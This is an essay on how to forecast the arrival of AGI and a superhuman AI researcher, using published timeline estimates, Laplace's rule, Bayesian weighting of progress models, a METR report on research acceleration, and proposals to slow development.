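In June 2026, Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If the first figure covers all of 2027, his estimates average about 17 percentage points a year through 2027, less than 4 a year over the next seven years and a little over 2 a year over the eleven after that. He thinks AGI is far more likely to arrive in 2027 than in 2034, even though 2034 is his median.

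He gives early dates because he thinks AI is in one sense already clever enough, since it can answer questions in quantum physics that are harder than most office work. It still gets confused, makes things up and misjudges its situation. Based on time horizons and similar measures, he thinks these weaknesses are shrinking fast, though for some of them he has only a subjective impression.

The later dates allow for several ways progress could slow. AI may find it harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there is less data to learn from. Written notes may be a poor substitute for learning on the job. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, could also hold research back more than he thinks. Beyond 2045, he is mostly allowing for the chance that he is fundamentally wrong about everything.

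Alexander forecasts the spread of AI separately. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were invaluable, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure. AI could also do much of the work of installing itself, whereas firms that bought computers had to hire people to run them. Regulation is his main reason for expecting a longer gap.

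He also forecasts something closer to the singularity, an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own laboratories and factories. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving within two years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. He also gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and multiplying the two 25% figures gives about a 6% chance of the more advanced AI by the end of 2029. On his view the chance should be higher than that, because a strong feedback loop would both bring AGI early and shorten the gap. It would still be much lower than his chance of AGI by the same date.

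Zvi Mowshowitz expects things to happen sooner. In TheZvi in November, he gave a little under even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and he thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence no meaningful chance that year. He concludes that a good plan must not need more time than 2027 allows, and must have a fallback if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and they don't. A government that intends to start inspecting AI companies in 2030 fails the first requirement, and a safety group that will have spent all its money by the end of next year fails the second.

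The test is useful because people can apply it without agreeing on a date. It is also hard to pass. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027, so he wants development to slow down.

### Objections from both sides

People who expect the singularity very soon can object that forecasters often give wide estimates to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion. Alexander partly admits this. He sided with Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning that he considered how such predictions usually turn out. Benjamin Todd had a similar habit of splitting the difference between trends, which made his forecasts too low. Lifland has since moved his own dates about three years earlier, so anyone who deferred to him in June now has to adopt the new dates or explain why not.

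Lifland and colleagues consider it incredibly urgent to pause AI development or slow it substantially if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. They could fairly worry that readers who hear "2034" will do nothing. Those readers would be misusing the distribution, because a 25% chance by 2027 is plenty of reason to act now.

Sceptics object that the middle position concedes too much. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators, while their opponents listen to people in the industry and extrapolate graphs of capability. Market prices have the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong. But prices are less useful for judging what is happening inside a laboratory, because investors haven't seen the unreleased models either.

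Tadepalli (2026) raises a narrower objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He points out that people with late dates usually dispute the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because other fields need data that AI companies find hard to collect. Evidence that AI research is speeding up should not change their minds about that step. He is right, so a tempered forecaster needs at least two estimates, one for each milestone.

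### The milestone and the base rate

A forecast should begin with a milestone, a deadline and any conditions, and the best milestone depends on what the forecast is for. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a comment from an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, treats recursive self-improvement as the core issue and dismisses questions such as whether AI tells jokes better than people as a distraction. But someone choosing a career in law would learn more from a forecast of how AI use will spread. The example below is a forecast of whether a superhuman AI researcher will exist by the end of 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development.

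The next step is a base rate, which for most events is how often they have happened in comparable cases. The singularity has no comparable cases. One substitute is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that every year offers the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success next year is

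1 ÷ (n + 2)

and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed without AGI, which puts the chance of AGI in the next three years at 3 ÷ 74, or about 4%.

Tom Davidson examined this method in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and told only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. Laplace's rule gives this person a strange starting point, with a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* concludes that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events because of this starting point.

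A more general version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains in plain terms. Davidson favoured a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Choosing 1 in 300 lowers the estimate for the next three years from 4% to about 0.8%.

Growing investment, by contrast, raises the estimate. The rule assigns 1960, when very few people worked on AI, the same chance of success as 2026. If research effort grew by a hypothetical 20% a year throughout, the next three years would contain nearly three quarters as much work as the previous 70 combined. When Davidson counted researchers' working years or computing power instead of calendar years, his estimates rose by a factor of two to four. In his central case, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% with calendar years, 8% with working years and 15% with computing power.

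Applying the same factor raises Laplace's 4% to 8–16% and the more careful 0.8% to about 2–3%. Neither figure is a good forecast, because the person in isolation doesn't know that AI has started proving famous theorems. But the exercise does show that decades of failure are weaker evidence against AGI than people often argue. This method puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% only if one expected in 1956 that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

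### Adding trends without trusting one of them

Current trends are much better evidence than the number of years since 1956. To turn a trend into a probability, a forecaster must judge when the measured quantity will reach some level and whether that level is enough for the milestone. Suppose time horizons keep growing steadily and have an 85% chance of reaching a working month well before the end of 2028, and there is a 40% chance that an AI with that horizon can replace the best researchers. Multiplying these invented figures gives a 34% chance of the milestone. Most of the uncertainty is about whether a one-month horizon is enough.

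Progress can also fall short of expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have taken time horizons to eight hours by August. That didn't happen, although the doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135, so progress was faster than before but not dramatically so. Over the whole year, his median date for the full automation of AI research slipped by about two years. The best models passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months after the date he had considered. He was right to revise his forecast when the faster progress didn't appear, but anyone who took its absence as proof of a plateau would have been badly wrong.

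A forecaster can avoid relying on a single trend by keeping several models of AI progress and giving each a weight. The example uses three models, and all its numbers are invented. In the strong feedback model, AI speeds up AI research more and more. In the steady trend model, capability keeps growing at about its recent pace. In the technical slowdown model, a shortage of chips, data or ideas slows progress.

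| Model | Starting weight | Chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Steady trend | 45% | 35% | 16% |
| Technical slowdown | 35% | 3% | 1% |

The total is about 33%, half of which comes from a model that probably isn't true. None of the models gives 33% by itself, so the figure reflects uncertainty about which one is right.

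### How far a report should move the estimate

Suppose a new report finds that AI is speeding up a leading company's research. The forecaster first judges how likely such a report would be under each model. These probabilities, called likelihoods, might be 0.6 with strong feedback, 0.3 with a steady trend and 0.1 with a technical slowdown. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster then multiplies each starting weight by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

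| Model | Starting weight × likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.120 | 41% |
| Steady trend | 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135 | 47% |
| Technical slowdown | 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 | 12% |

With the new weights, the chance of the milestone rises from 33% to about 50%. The size of the increase depends heavily on the ratios between the likelihoods, not their absolute values.

| Likelihoods (strong feedback, steady trend, technical slowdown) | New estimate |
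|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 43% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.02 | 59% |

In the top row, the report would be equally likely whichever model was true, so it teaches nothing, however alarming it sounds.

The likelihoods for METR's report on Anthropic depend on how easily something other than a strong feedback loop could have produced the same findings. Tadepalli thinks this could have happened quite easily. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips to experiment with. A model of Greenblatt's implies that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending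 and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

Tadepalli also revised his own reading of the staff polls. He had earlier shown that AI could explain most of Anthropic's acceleration if it made researchers seven times as fast. He then worked out that a company with that speedup would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculated that this corresponds to making researchers only about 1.3 times as fast. Because GPT-5.2 was already useful, this figure understates the total benefit of AI, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between 1.3 and 7.

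Someone who finds these points persuasive might use the likelihoods in the second row and get 43%, while someone who trusts METR's private evidence might prefer those in the fourth. Two people who disagree about one report can therefore have forecasts that differ by 16 percentage points.

Starting weights matter even more. Using the likelihoods in the third row, a sceptic who began with 5% on strong feedback, 35% on a steady trend and 60% on a technical slowdown would move from 18% to 32%. An enthusiast who began with 50%, 40% and 10% would move from 54% to 66%. Both would have responded correctly to the same report, but the gap between their forecasts would shrink by only about three points. It would take several independent reports to bring their forecasts close together.

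The same report can also be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards an earlier date for the full automation of AI research but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. The report made him much more confident in the first step, because research labour seemed to have grown a great deal over a fairly small rise in capability.

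He learned little from it about whether a shortage of chips will eventually make extra labour useless. A doubling of pace is hard to reconcile with the most extreme view, that labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster, but it is compatible with a limit at several times today's pace. He also notes that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of how much progress a given amount of effort yields, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. He concludes that an explosion "could still go either way".

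### Errors of complacency and of alarm

The most common complacent error is to treat an unproven claim as false. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence, which is a good reason to give the report less weight but not to conclude that progress is slow. A related error is to wait for outside confirmation. Mowshowitz, who had taken the companies at their word, made only minor changes to his forecast after the report, as he wrote in TheZvi. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. People who ignore such statements until an outsider checks them will revise their forecasts late and in large jumps.

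Complacent forecasters also tend to explain away each achievement after it happens. They may have good reasons to find a famous proof less impressive than they expected, but if they had called it an important sign in advance, they should still have changed their forecast somewhat. Forecasters who plan only for the median date also ignore evidence they claim to accept. On Alexander's figures, AGI has a one-in-two chance of arriving before 2034, and a person who makes no preparations for that is betting that it won't.

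The easiest mistake on the alarmed side is to count one source several times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) identifies METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind November's warnings. It also notes that the people giving those warnings belong to a small community; Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, for example, are married. Someone who read METR's report, then the AI Futures Project's new dates, then Christiano's lectures could easily think three groups had independently reached the same conclusion.

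In the invented example, counting the report once gives 50%. Applying the same likelihoods again for a second article based on that report raises the estimate to 62%, and doing so for a third raises it to 70%. Those articles should have moved the estimate only as far as their new evidence justified. Christiano's lectures do add some new evidence, since he also relies on AI's results in mathematics. Epoch AI's April study of public measures is a better example of separate evidence because it did not depend on METR's access to Anthropic, though it covers some of the same models.

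Alarmed forecasters can also err by updating only upward. Few people announce that an unremarkable report has made them less worried. But if a dramatic report would raise the estimate from 33% to 50%, its absence must lower the estimate. In the example, such a report had a 29% chance of appearing, so if an investigation had found nothing of the kind, the estimate should have fallen to about 26%.

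Tadepalli sees this asymmetry in the reaction to METR. Many people who changed their minds about Anthropic did not react when Google DeepMind became a leading AI company again. He too had assumed DeepMind would not catch up, because he thought better unreleased models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. If help from AI already determined which company leads, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. DeepMind's recovery is evidence against that theory, but only modest evidence, because outsiders cannot compare the companies' unreleased models.

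### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's dates, like the milestone in the example, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a forecast is conditional, and it has to be combined with the chance that the condition holds. Suppose there is a 25% chance that companies or governments slow development enough to matter before the end of 2028, and that this would cut the chance of the milestone from 50% to 15%. The unconditional forecast is

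0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 15% ≈ 41%

If the chance of a slowdown is 50%, the answer falls to about 33%. The correction should probably be larger, because governments and companies are most likely to act if AI is improving very fast, which is when the milestone would otherwise have arrived.

In 2026, Dario Amodei publicly called for all the leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Such proposals, usually called "pacing", range from limiting the speed of progress to stopping it completely.

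Limiting the pace of AI progress requires a way to measure it. According to TheZvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity had improved and proposed perplexity as a pacing measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but much recent progress came from training models to reason after they had learned to predict text, and a limit on perplexity alone might not restrict that kind of progress.

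Support for a slowdown is only weak evidence that one will happen. Each company has a reason to keep going if it suspects the others will, and the president's opposition makes a binding American rule less likely for now. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question could still publish noticeably different dates if one puts the chance of an effective slowdown at 10% and the other puts it at 50%.

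Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, someone who predicted one could blame any delayed release. The forecaster should therefore define a substantial slowdown in advance, for instance as an agreement that delays the largest training runs at two leading companies by at least six months. The forecast is then scored only if no such slowdown happens.

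### Keeping a record and watching for signs

A useful forecast record states the milestone, the deadline, the conditions, the probability and the main reasons for it. It should also state what would change the forecaster's mind, because it is hard to judge evidence fairly once it has arrived. The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts and grades its old ones. The model it released in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, with the reminder "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August the group's dates hardly changed. Readers can judge November's large jump more easily because they can see how each revision came about.

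A forecaster can score a forecast of the final milestone only once, so they should also assign probabilities to smaller questions that resolve every few months. The signs in the table could serve as such questions, though their thresholds are matters of judgment.

| Date | Raise the estimate if | Lower the estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Outside investigators find that AI has roughly doubled the pace at a second leading company | They find little effect at a company that uses AI just as heavily |
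| October 2027 | AI reliably does tasks inside OpenAI that take people two hours | It is still limited to tasks of less than half an hour |
| End of 2027 | AI agents answer open research questions well enough for expert reviewers to accept the work | Reviewers still reject most of it for poor judgment |
| March 2028 | OpenAI has an AI that advances AI research by itself | OpenAI is far from this goal and has not slowed down on purpose |
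| End of 2028 | Progress stays fast although chips are scarce | Progress slows because experiments are waiting for chips |

The thresholds for October 2027 come from Naam's analysis of real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark results gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long. The gap alone doesn't rule out an early date, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, so the growth rate matters more. If the task length doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a little over two hours in October 2027. If it is still under half an hour by then, the doubling time is more than a year.

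OpenAI set the March 2028 target itself, so meeting it would be stronger evidence if outsiders confirmed the result. If Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, that would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because a careful forecaster has already taken METR's report into account.

Some events hardly change the weights because they would be common under every model in the example. These include a new record on a benchmark that was already close to its ceiling, a chief executive's remark, a fall in technology shares and a bad answer from a chatbot.

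Time passing without the milestone is also evidence. Suppose that, after the report, the forecaster gives the milestone a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under strong feedback, 10% under a steady trend and essentially none under a technical slowdown. If 2027 ends without it and nobody has slowed development, her weight on strong feedback falls from 41% to about 26%, and her probability of the milestone by the end of 2028 falls from 50% to about 31%. That is close to her starting forecast, but it now covers only the following twelve months.
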